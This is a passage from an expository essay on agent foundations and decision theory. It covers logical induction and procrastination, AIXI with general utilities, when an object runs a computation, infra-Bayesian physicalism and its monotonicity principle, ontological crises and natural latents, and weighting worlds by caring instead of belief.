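Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, but accepts that an agent using it may procrastinate forever if waiting has some benefit. The difficulty is that a statement such as "this program will eventually halt" can be false without any proof that it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns not to expect halting from programs that follow a provable pattern of never halting. But without a proof, the probability it assigns to a program halting can stay above zero forever.

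Suppose that pressing the button reduces the agent's utility by 1 until a certain program halts, and by nothing afterwards. The program never halts, but no proof of this exists, and the inductor's probability that it will halt settles at 0.97. Pressing today is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Waiting for the program to halt is worth 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−10) = 9.4, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same on every later day, so the agent never presses the button and ends up with −10. A trader can't exploit this mistake by repeatedly betting against halting, because no theorem ever rules out that the program will halt, and the trader's possible losses would therefore have no limit.

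An agent can make the same mistake about its own future choices. The paradox began as a puzzle about an endless series of agents, one for each day, who all want somebody to press the button. Each leaves it alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. If each agent trusts the proofs of the next, they can all conclude that a later agent will press it, so nobody ever does.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about this kind of trust. If every theory in an endless series includes the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then the theories can be true only of nonstandard number systems, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a system, "someone presses the button on day n" can be true for some n even though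 nobody presses it on any ordinary day.

Demski compares an agent's false belief that it will stop procrastinating to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is logically consistent. The agent has examined its own decisions as well as it can and still thinks it will probably press the button. The people who built the agent might object strongly to this behaviour, and Demski leaves open what feedback would prevent it.

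### Utilities for universal agents

Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that uses a form of the universal prior for environments that respond to its actions. It chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace total reward with any continuous utility function on histories. The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so continuity again ensures that a best policy exists. The utility function need not involve rewards, but the continuity requirement excludes the original button example.

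Some programs in the prior stop producing observations after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore sum to less than one. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function must also assign values to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability instead as ignorance about what comes next. Their rule assigns it to the worst possible continuation.

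The interpretation can change which policy is best. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, multiplied by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Whenever it chooses 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 1. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + ... = 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This adds 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so always choosing 2 is better than always choosing 1. When rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the two interpretations give the same values.

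Treating the missing probability as ignorance also makes the values somewhat easier to compute. If the agent's beliefs and its continuous, non-negative utility function are lower semicomputable, so is the expected utility of the best policy. This can fail if stopping means death, for instance when rewards can be negative. Even where the result holds, lower estimates don't generally show which of two policies is better, because either estimate may still rise. Wyeth and Hutter add that the result does not directly improve on known ways of approximating AIXI, and that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. In a forum post, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

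## Preferences about which computations are run

A programmer who thinks that a mind is a computation may want no mind to suffer, whether it runs on a brain or a computer. He cares which computations occur, regardless of what runs them. In Wei Dai's theory, an agent has preferences about the execution histories of programs. Dai later remarked that this format could represent any conceivable preference except one about uncomputable universes. But a program has the same execution history whether or not anything ever runs it, so to stop a simulation of someone in agony, the programmer has to know which programs the physical world runs. Treating the physical world as one large program, as Dai does, doesn't solve this problem, because the programmer must then recognise the simulation within that program's history.

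### What makes an object run a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. Radiation keeps changing the rock slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on up to s₇. We define "A" to mean that the rock is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" to mean that it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

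The same method works for any other automaton. If running some automaton is enough to have a mind, the rock has that mind. Oron Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, adds that each person's brain would run infinitely many automata, each constituting a different mind. The programmer's preference would then be useless, because every kind of suffering would occur whatever he did.

The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* replies that the rock contributes nothing. By Putnam's method, even the list 1, 2, 3 and so on runs any program, since we can match each number to one of the program's steps. But the matching is a list of those steps, so whoever writes it has already done the computing. The post adds that not every matching does the computing in advance, because computer scientists can limit how much work a translation does. The programmer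 could adopt such a limit, but whether a borderline object was suffering would then depend on the limit he chose.

Chalmers replies instead that to run an automaton, an object must follow the automaton's rule in circumstances that don't arise as well as in those that do. Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. If slightly different radiation had hit it at 12:03, it might have entered a state that is neither A nor B. And if the automaton also has states C and D, which it doesn't visit on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to the rule that D follows C.

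But Chalmers finds that a rock needs only two extra parts to pass, a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays at any setting it is given. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's states to the states the automaton actually visits. With the dial at 2, we match them to a run that starts from an unvisited state. We continue with new settings until every state of the automaton has a match, and the rock then follows the whole rule reliably.

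Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because nothing can alter their course once they have started. Adding inputs helps only to a limited extent, because an object with a dial and a record of all its inputs runs every automaton that would give the same outputs as the object. For example, if a device that always outputs 0 has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also runs an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

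He solves this by describing a state as a list of values, one for each of many parts, like the cells of a grid. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rule must hold for every combination of values. With 100 parts that can each take two values, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Very few objects have regions that affect one another in the right way for every combination, so a rock doesn't run a complex automaton of this kind, and the programmer's preference can guide his choices again.

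On this account, whether someone suffers depends partly on events that never happen. The philosopher Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection that a brain isn't using could change what the person experiences. It seems not, yet blocking it changes which automaton the brain runs. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) weakens Putnam's claim and argues that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the same series of states as any given automaton does on one run. If going through the series is enough for suffering, the programmer again has to count Putnam's rock as suffering.

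### Answers that the world depends on

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, also uses a counterfactual to define running a computation, but it varies the computation's answer instead of the object's state. Kosoy explains in an interview with Daniel Filan (2022) that, under this theory, the universe runs a computation if the physical world would look different had the answer been different.

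Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of possible answers to all the computations under consideration. If the only computation is 17 × 23, and the agent considers only the correct answer 391 and the incorrect answer 381, then Γ = {381, 391}. With more computations, each member of Γ gives an answer to every one of them, and most members include at least one wrong answer.

Let α be the set of answers that are consistent with the physical history of the world. If someone does the multiplication on a working calculator and it shows 391, then α = {391}. If nobody ever does it and nothing else depends on the answer, then α = {381, 391}. The multiplication is instantiated when α contains only one answer. A computation with more than two possible answers can also be partly instantiated. For example, if 4,001 were a third possibility, a rough estimate would rule it out without deciding between the other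 two.

The agent has preferences over pairs (γ, α), where γ is the true answer and α is a set of answers that contains γ. A loss function gives each pair a number, and lower is better. An agent that wants the multiplication done could assign a loss of 0 to (391, {391}) and (381, {381}), and a loss of 1 to the two pairs in which α is {381, 391}.

Physical theories describe particles or fields, not α, so the agent needs a way to derive beliefs about α from beliefs about physics. Kosoy and Appel's method, the bridge transform, starts from beliefs about how the physical world and the answers are related. Suppose a solar calculator has a 0.7 probability of getting enough light to do the multiplication. If it gets enough light, it will show the right answer, and otherwise it will stay blank.

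The bridge transform permits a set α if we could replace the true answer with any other member of α, without changing the physical world, and not contradict the agent's beliefs. Suppose a working calculator shows 391 as the answer to a multiplication. Then α can't be {381, 391}, because replacing 391 with 381 would mean that a working calculator shows the wrong answer. If the screen is blank, the replacement doesn't contradict the agent's beliefs, so the multiplication may not have run.

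For a computation with two possible answers, the probability that it isn't instantiated is at most the overlap between what the two answers predict about the physical world. Here both answers predict a blank screen with probability 0.3 and otherwise predict different numbers, so the overlap is 0.3 and the multiplication runs with a probability of at least 0.7. If the calculator always had light but showed the wrong one of the two numbers 10 percent of the time, the predictions would overlap by 0.1 for each number, or 0.2 in total, so the multiplication would run with a probability of at least 0.8.

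### Choosing by the worst case

This method fails if the agent assigns each answer a single probability. If the agent is certain that the answer is 391, replacing 391 with 381 contradicts its beliefs even when the calculator is off, so the multiplication always counts as running. The method also fails if the agent gives each answer a probability of 0.5, because replacing every 381 with 391 would make 391 certain, which again contradicts its beliefs. The agent must allow every probability from 0 to 1 for each answer. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that no single probability describes.

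Infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory that Kosoy and Appel build on, represents such beliefs as a set of probability distributions. The agent finds each option's highest expected loss across the distributions in the set, then chooses the option for which that loss is lowest.

Kosoy's framework keeps a loss function, but its worst-case rule violates the independence axiom, so it preserves less of the utility-function approach than it seemed to earlier. Suppose one bet pays 1 if the answer is 391 and another pays 1 if it is 381. Each bet is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent is indifferent between them. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose a bet, its expected payoff is 0.5 whichever answer is correct, so it prefers a mixture of the two bets to either one.

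The agent can assign ordinary probabilities to many hypotheses about physics, each with its own list of physical states. The bridge transform translates each hypothesis into beliefs about computations, and the agent then averages the worst-case losses. Because the loss function is not defined in terms of physical states, it still applies if the agent changes its mind about physics.

The agent's own program is one of the computations in Γ. To judge a policy, the agent keeps only the distributions in which its program follows that policy. It also uses its program to find itself in the world. For example, to tell whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program would raise its left hand on seeing one, and then that it would raise its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running the agent's program with a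 red room as input.

A simulation could start the agent's program with false memories. An agent that held itself responsible for what it did in such a simulation could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore make the agent responsible only for decisions at the end of a series of experiences that the world has run from the beginning.

This theory lets the programmer care about people he will never observe, because his loss function can depend on any computation. Someone who wants diamonds to exist can choose a theory of physics that defines them, and then want the world to run computations of that theory that contain many diamonds. But a simulated diamond is then as good as a real one, and the painter who wants her valley to stay beautiful could not prefer the real valley to a perfect simulation of it. Kosoy accepts this in her interview with Filan and says some people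 may find it liberating.

### Why running more is never worse

When the calculator's screen is blank, the bridge transform permits both α = {381, 391} and α = {391}. The set {391} can't conflict with the agent's beliefs because it has no other member to replace 391 with. So the agent can be certain that a computation is running, but never certain that it isn't.

Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that any description of the world may leave out finer details, which may depend on further computations. Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering humans without our knowing it. If the theory let an agent rule this out, learning more about the fine structure of the world could add possibilities the agent had already excluded.

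The agent plans for the worst case, so it can't act on a preference that a computation not run. Suppose someone assigns a loss of 1 if the multiplication runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case is always that it runs, so switching the calculator off doesn't reduce the expected loss. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function leads to the same expected losses as one that satisfies their monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never increases the loss.

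The programmer can still have some of his preferences. Suppose the world might run a happy life, a life of suffering, both or neither. He could assign these losses:

| What the world runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither life | 10 |
| The life of suffering | 9 |
| The happy life | 1 |
| Both lives | 1 |

He then prefers the happy life to the life of suffering. But he can't prefer an empty world to the life of suffering, or the happy life alone to both lives together, and a wish to prevent suffering consists mainly of these preferences. The principle also implies that no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything, that creating a separate world can never be bad, and that no fate is worse than death for a selfish agent.

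One of several replies Kosoy has considered is that humans may not be the kind of agent the theory describes. They took centuries to stop thinking that minds have a special place in nature, so their preferences may not suit a physicalist theory. The principle would then be harmless to people, but the theory would no longer help the programmer express what he wants.

Another reply is that nobody can be certain that death is the end. If an agent assigns some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst fates without violating the principle. But this makes a preference about suffering depend on a belief about the afterlife, and someone who is sure there isn't one can still think that some lives are worse than none.

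Kosoy also suggests that the universe can run only a limited number of computations, so running one that we don't value takes the place of one that we do. This gives the programmer a reason to stop a simulation of agony, but only if something better could run instead. More strangely, she suggests that people in a hell might have no experiences at all, in which case we are confused when we think hell is worse than death.

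Kosoy and Appel argued that the principle might still do little harm if an AI followed it when acting for someone, because people rarely have to choose between destroying everything and something worse. They found an exception, in which an AI that wanted to satisfy both Alice and Bob might create a separate world for each. If Alice's world contained a copy of Bob in torment, the AI would not count this against the plan. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still regarded the principle's conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to it, and every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

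### Ogren's revision

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. This version replaces the original bridge transform with a conservative one. Roughly, where the original permits several sets α, the new one keeps the largest, which means that the world runs as few computations as possible. When the calculator is blank, the conservative transform keeps {381, 391} and discards {391}, so the agent can conclude that the multiplication isn't running.

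The difference appears in the worst-case expected losses of two people who can leave the solar calculator out or cover it up. One assigns a loss of 1 if the multiplication doesn't run, and the other assigns a loss of 1 if it does:

| | Left out | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it to run, either version | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wants it not to run, original version | 1 | 1 |
| Wants it not to run, Ogren's version | 0.7 | 0 |

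Under Ogren's version, the second person has a reason to cover the calculator, and the programmer has a reason to stop the simulation of agony. Applying the new transform a second time changes nothing, as we would expect if its results already describe which computations run.

But under the revision, learning more can make the agent accept a possibility it had excluded, which Kosoy and Appel wanted to prevent. Suppose the calculator is covered and the agent doesn't know the answer. The conservative transform then implies that the multiplication isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the answer is 391, there is no other answer to replace it with, and the transform implies that the multiplication *is* running. This can't happen in the original version, because the agent never excludes the possibility that the multiplication is running.

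Kosoy and Appel suggest a partial defence in their original article. The agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the answer, something physical does depend on that answer. This would give the programmer a reason not to find out exactly what a suffering person would think and feel, since knowing this would amount to running the computation. He could still use rough reasoning to establish that the experience would be terrible. Ogren regards this as an advantage, though he notes that fear of running harmful computations might stop an agent from learning what it needs to know.

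The main open question is whether agents of this kind can learn well. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to harm learning in some way. Ogren does not prove this either way. He calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Such a theory would include a definition of an agent's regret (how much worse it does than an agent that knew the truth from the start) and proven limits on it. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning that focuses on mathematics, because an agent exploring the physical world may make irreversible mistakes.

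No one has shown that the conservative transform is the right one. Ogren hopes that someone will find a list of reasonable requirements that only one transform satisfies. His proofs assume finite sets of answers and physical states, although he expects them to extend to infinite sets.

### One copy or two

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a thousand identical simulations of a person in agony are no worse than one. The set α records whether the world depends on the answer to a computation, and it stays the same however many machines compute that answer. So if two servers run exactly the same simulation of a person in pain, switching off only one of them doesn't make things any better.

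Many people would find this hard to accept, but counting the copies is also difficult. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine moving the two servers into the same room, then replacing them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She also asks whether a computer with thicker wires contains more copies of what it runs. It is unclear where two copies become one, and she concludes that the number of copies isn't well defined. Chalmers's definition doesn't settle how many there are, because we could treat a pair of duplicate circuits as two sets of parts or as one set of larger parts.

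Oesterheld's preference-detector counts overlapping structures repeatedly. A theory that counts each computation only once also avoids this problem if all those structures run the same computation.

But the rule makes very small differences matter. Suppose the simulated people see the same things until a speck of dust appears in front of one of them. From then on they are two computations, so a loss function that adds up suffering will count the rest of their pain twice instead of once, although the speck barely changes what either of them feels.

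The theory does recognise copies that have different experiences, such as one that enters a red room and one that enters a green room. The loss function must then specify how to combine their losses. For selfish agents, Kosoy and Appel use the loss of the best-off copy. If one copy has a loss of 2 and the other a loss of 7, the agent's loss is 2, so it would accept torment for the second copy to make the first slightly happier. Ogren's version permits many other rules, such as using the average loss or the loss of the worst-off copy.

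The number of copies doesn't affect the beliefs of Kosoy's agent either, although some philosophers think a person should consider a universe with ten copies of them ten times as likely as a universe with one, other things being equal. The agent can largely ignore any hypothesis that the universe is large enough to run every computation somewhere, because in such a universe nothing the agent does could add or prevent a computation. A programmer who counted every copy could not ignore that universe so easily, because stopping one simulation would still leave one fewer person in pain, even if infinitely many others remained.

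## Preferences about things that may not exist or may be redescribed

The missionary wants souls to be saved. In Jeffrey's theory she can value the proposition that a soul is saved without describing it in physical terms, and in infra-Bayesian physicalism she could value it if souls were computations. But neither theory has a rule for what she should want if she comes to think there are no souls, or that what she used to call a soul is a pattern of activity in a brain.

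### Missing, non-physical and redescribed things

Suppose someone's utility is the number of souls saved, but there are no souls. The function is still well defined, but it equals 0 whatever happens, so it can't guide any choice. Here 0 is the worst possible utility, but it would be the best possible if she instead subtracted one for every lost soul. If she cares about the fraction of souls saved, her utility is 0/0, which is undefined.

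Moral facts raise a different problem. Suppose a man wants people to do what is right, and thinks that rightness is real but not physical. If his utility function takes a list of particles as its input, the list doesn't include rightness, so the function's value is undefined. He can add moral facts to his description of the world, though a physicalist will say there are none to add. A mathematician who thinks numbers exist outside space and time is in a similar position, but the problem is less likely to affect her choices, because nothing she does can change whether numbers exist.

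Heat is real, but many eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought it was a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed this and liked hot baths wanted, in a sense, plenty of caloric in the water. Caloric doesn't exist, but the water can still be hot, so his utility function needs to be restated in terms of moving molecules. Persons may be like heat. Physical theories don't include them, but few people conclude that persons don't exist.

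### Translating between two models

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may not be defined. Defining utility on the agent's perceptions would avoid such crises, because perceptions keep the same form when the agent's theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for those effects.

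His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the new state produces an observation. The old and new models must share the same actions and observations. A probabilistic map φ gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states t, and the utility of s is then the average:

U_new(s) = sum over t of φ(t | s)·U_old(t)

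To choose φ, de Blanc introduces a second map, from old states to new ones. If both maps are good, we can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating back. The same should work in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right observations. He measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and infinite when the predicted distribution gives zero probability to something that can happen. He chooses the pair of maps with the lowest total divergence.

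In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the new cells and the old ones and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different answers, but the best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second cell with the old second cell and the fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle cell with the old second or third cell, with a probability of about one half each. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, which has utility 1, while every other cell has utility 0. If it had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the new middle cell would have a utility of about 0.5 and the new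 fourth cell a utility of 1.

Even these maps produce errors. If the agent moves right from the new middle cell, it will certainly reach the fourth cell, but the translated prediction gives that cell a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50, because the old corridor is too short.

Symmetry can leave the answer undetermined. Suppose a coin lies under a cloth and the agent wants it to be heads up. The agent can turn the coin over or leave it alone, but it only ever sees the cloth. The new model has two states, 1 and 2. Turning the coin swaps them, and leaving it alone does nothing. Matching heads with either 1 or 2 gives a total divergence of zero. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states, so there is no basis for choosing between the two matches, although they lead to opposite goals. Treating each new state as half heads and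 half tails doesn't help, because the divergence rises to 8 bits and both states have the same utility. An observation that differed between heads and tails would determine which match to use.

The method also produces a mapping when nothing in the new model corresponds to the old states. Suppose the missionary's old model has two states, "saved" and "lost", which look the same to her. Preaching leads to "saved" from either state, and waiting changes nothing. Her new model has no souls and only one state, so φ must give that state some probability p of counting as "saved". Three of the four transitions in the old model end in "saved" and one in "lost", so the divergence is −3·log p − log(1 − p). This is lowest when p = 3/4, so a world without souls counts as three quarters saved. This number doesn't affect her choices, since it is the same whatever she does, but it depends only on which actions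 the old model happened to include.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models or agents that acquire new senses.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks how one agent could act on the preferences of another who has a different model of the world. A latent variable is something that a model infers instead of observing directly. Nearly everything people care about is latent, including trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about the true values of these variables rather than their estimates of them. A man whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even though he will never find out.

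Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person doesn't just want to think that ghosts are happy. His preference is therefore about the actual world, but its input is an item in his own model, which may match nothing in the world. A helper who uses his model will share its mistakes, while a helper with a better model may find that the better model contains nothing the preference applies to.

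Asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. A genocide that isn't in the pictures won't affect the ranking. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves, the AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could describe its possible actions instead, but the person may lack the concepts to understand them, as people before modern science would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

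The pointers problem is to determine whether a latent variable corresponds to anything outside the model and, if so, what. De Blanc's method addresses only the second part, which is why it matched "saved" to something even in a world without souls. For the first part, Wentworth suggests looking for predictive power. We can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with very different concepts could notice the pattern we call "tree".

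### Variables that survive a change of theory

*Natural Latents* (2025) makes this idea precise by giving conditions under which a variable in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. Take two parts of the world, such as the water at each end of a bath. A variable is a natural latent over them if it satisfies:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
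- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature nearly satisfies both conditions once the water has settled. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end, and if we already know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move at one end barely helps us predict how they move at the other.

Suppose a chemist who believes in caloric and a physicist who believes in molecules make the same predictions about both ends of the bath. The physicist's variables also satisfy mediation, but we don't know whether they include temperature. If they left open whether the water was at 35 or 40 degrees, measuring one end would reveal which, and so tell us something new about the other end. That would violate mediation, so the physicist's variables must already determine the temperature. The chemist can keep his preference for hot baths, because any theory that explains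 how the two ends are related must determine the temperature his preference refers to.

This guarantee requires redundancy. A rival theory could explain the connection with a variable that completely describes the water at one end, which satisfies mediation. Anything we couldn't work out from that end might then have no counterpart in the theory.

A natural latent contains the least information that mediates between the two parts and the most information that both parts carry. *Natural Latents* suggests that many different minds are therefore likely to use such variables. A mind with limited capacity has reason to keep only what it needs for prediction, and one that can't rely on any single source has reason to track information that several sources share.

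The missionary and the agent with the hidden coin have no such guarantee. The saved and the lost look the same to the missionary, for example. Their variables might still have counterparts in a new theory, but the theory could predict everything they observe without including any. The conditions also concern what helps prediction, and people may value other things. A dying man's last thought may matter greatly to his daughter without leaving traces in two separate places. Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, people still have to discover which words in the two theories refer to the same variable.

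### What to do when the concept fails

A believer who concludes that souls probably don't exist could drop her preference about them, transfer it to the nearest substitute, or keep it on the condition that souls exist. Suppose the missionary, who no longer ranks souls strictly above everything else, can spend a year either preaching or running a clinic. If souls exist, preaching would save souls worth 100 in total. The clinic would relieve pain, and that relief is worth 20 whether or not souls exist. She now thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they do.

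If her preference is void, preaching is worth 0 and she chooses the clinic. If she keeps it conditionally, preaching is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, and she again chooses the clinic, though she would preach if the chance were above 20 percent. If she decides that she really wanted peace of mind for her listeners, which is worth 30, she goes on preaching.

If she keeps the preference conditionally, she can use ordinary expected utility theory, with a constant utility for outcomes without souls. The constant normally cancels out when she compares options, but it matters if she can affect how many souls there are, for example by having a child whose soul might be lost. She then has to decide whether a lost soul is worse than no soul, and her original preference may not determine the answer. Treating the preference as void leads to the same choices once she is certain that souls don't exist. Before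 then, she needs a threshold of doubt at which she drops the preference, and a small piece of evidence could push her past it.

The entry *ontological crisis* in the encyclopedia of LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives loss of faith as a clear example of such a crisis. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai replies that it is at most a mild one. The believer's world contained gods, herself, other people and matter, and her new world is the same except that the number of gods is zero. This is a small change compared with coming to see the world as made of particles.

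But a small revision to a description can change preferences greatly. A reader of Dai's post considers someone who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. If the revised description leaves God out, the things this person used to ignore become the only things that matter. The missionary had the same kind of preference when she held that a saved soul outweighs any amount of comfort. If she keeps that preference on the condition that souls exist, however, her choices will still depend entirely on souls even if the chance that they exist is one in a billion, and will change only if it is exactly zero.

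Dai's main example is a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its utility function depends on the coins in its model, which also contains furniture and people. A prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics, the utility function no longer receives the inputs it was defined on, and the robot crashes. Treating its preference as void would also leave the robot useless, even though the coins are still on the floor. Similarly, someone who wanted hot baths only if caloric exists would have lost that preference when physicists rejected caloric, although water could still be heated. Before applying any of the three policies for failed concepts, we therefore have to decide whether the thing is missing or only redescribed.

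According to Dai, people avoid the robot's fate because they never fully replace their everyday model. They use physics to improve particular predictions but still think in terms of themselves, other people and objects. So they can care about pain without deciding which patterns of particles constitute it, and be selfish without a physical definition of themselves. Dai doubts that this approach would still work in a future where a person might have a vast number of copies or merge into a group mind with no clear boundaries.

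Dai also suggests that there may be no acceptable translation. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so a translation would have to be principled, but evolution assembled the everyday model haphazardly and may have left no principled way to translate it. A reader replies that the problem has too many solutions, because many translations would keep the robot collecting change in familiar surroundings. The two points are compatible, because if many translations agree in familiar surroundings but disagree elsewhere, and nothing favours one of them, then choosing one is arbitrary, as Dai fears.

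### Caring about worlds instead of believing in them

An agent that keeps a preference on the condition that its object exists needs a probability that the object exists. In *Preferences without Existence*, Scott Garrabrant proposed doing without such probabilities. On this view, as Benya (2014) describes it in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, every mathematically possible world exists equally, and an agent cares about some worlds more than others instead of asking which one is real. In some world, a version of her is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky. She doesn't prepare for this because she cares more about simple, orderly worlds, with weights like those of the universal prior.

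Her choices can't reveal whether these weights are beliefs or degrees of caring. The walker in the earlier umbrella example gave rain a 0.6 chance and valued staying dry at 10 without an umbrella and 5 with one, and getting wet at 0, so taking the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it 4. A second walker thinks that rainy and dry worlds both exist, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. She does the same sum and gets the same totals. A third thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but cares 1.2 times as much about what happens in the rain and 0.8 times as much about what happens when it is dry. Her totals are:

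- Take the umbrella: 0.5 × 1.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 5
- Leave it: 0.5 × 1.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4

Only the product of probability and caring affects the totals, so we can double one and halve the other for any world without changing any choice. Savage's theory gets unique probabilities by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and choices can't fully test that assumption.

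The two also make the same choices after seeing evidence. Suppose clouds appear before rain 90 percent of the time and before dry weather 20 percent of the time. After seeing clouds, a believer gives rain a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and dry weather a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Someone who weights worlds by how much she cares about them decides in advance what to do if she sees clouds, as in updateless decision theory. For her, the cloudy worlds with rain weigh 0.54 and those with dry weather weigh 0.08, so she makes the same choice.

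The equivalence holds only if value adds up across worlds. Suppose someone wants great art to exist in at least one world. She gets this if all worlds exist and half of them contain great art, but if only one of these worlds exists, chosen at random, she has an even chance of getting nothing. Garrabrant similarly says in a comment on Benya's post that he might care differently if there were a single, randomly selected universe, and he attributes this to risk aversion.

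Another reader of the post argued that the same move could rescue any theory. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere. He could admit that most of his copies live in solar systems without a teapot, but say he cares more about the copies whose solar systems have one. Similarly, physicists who disagree about which worlds are simplest might expect different results from a particle collider. After the experiment, those who were wrong could say they had made no prediction and had merely cared more about worlds with a different result.

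Garrabrant accepts that no objective principle separates his weights from those of the man with the teapot. He compares this with killing, which he doesn't think would stop being wrong if he changed his mind about it. The reader counted the lack of an objective principle against the theory, since a theory deserves no credit for agreeing with ordinary experience if any theory can do so. The objection is fair, but it also applies to choices that we explain by belief. The losing physicists would have lost the same bets whether they described their weights as beliefs or as caring, and nothing in their choices requires us to call the weights beliefs.

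Benya finds the view plausible but doubts that people care about simplicity as much as it requires. Suppose a voice from the sky tells everyone on Earth that all possible worlds exist equally. If describing this event takes an extra 100 bits, a world containing it gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the same world without it. Benya cares less about such worlds, but not that much less. A believer in the universal prior could reply that this number is the event's probability, but someone who says it measures caring has to revise it if it doesn't match how much people find they care.

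Dai suggests in reply that people may not care about simplicity as such. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so how much it cares about each possible world can't differ too much from the weight some universal prior gives that world. An agent using that prior would then look reasonable to us even if its values were wrong.

*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, a later forum essay, rejects simplicity as the starting point for weighting worlds. If a voice from a burning bush explained convincingly that this was the most just of all worlds, it would be odd to walk away because one had already decided to care only about mathematically simple ones. The essay gives simplicity 0.1 percent of the initial weight and spreads the rest over worlds that stand out in other ways, such as being especially dramatic, beautiful or good. Observation then restores most of the usual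 emphasis on simple worlds. A dramatic world would probably contain dragons, whereas in ours all objects fall with the same acceleration, so our actions affect simple worlds directly and dramatic ones only indirectly.

The essay puts the chance that the roundabout way works at a quarter of 0.1 percent. Simple worlds then contribute 0.1 percent to the importance of what one does here, and all other worlds together contribute about 0.025 percent, a fifth of the total. Further adjustments, mainly for not knowing what would help the other worlds, reduce their share to about 1 percent. The essay describes these numbers as more or less made up.

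By the same reckoning, the possibility that an existing religion is true gets about one part in 10,000 of the influence on a person's choices. This gives someone who has lost her faith a reason to say an occasional prayer, but not to arrange her life around heaven. The essay limits the utility available from each way of weighting worlds, because otherwise an infinite reward would outweigh everything else, even with a weight of one in 10,000.

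## Why unbounded utility conflicts with the axioms

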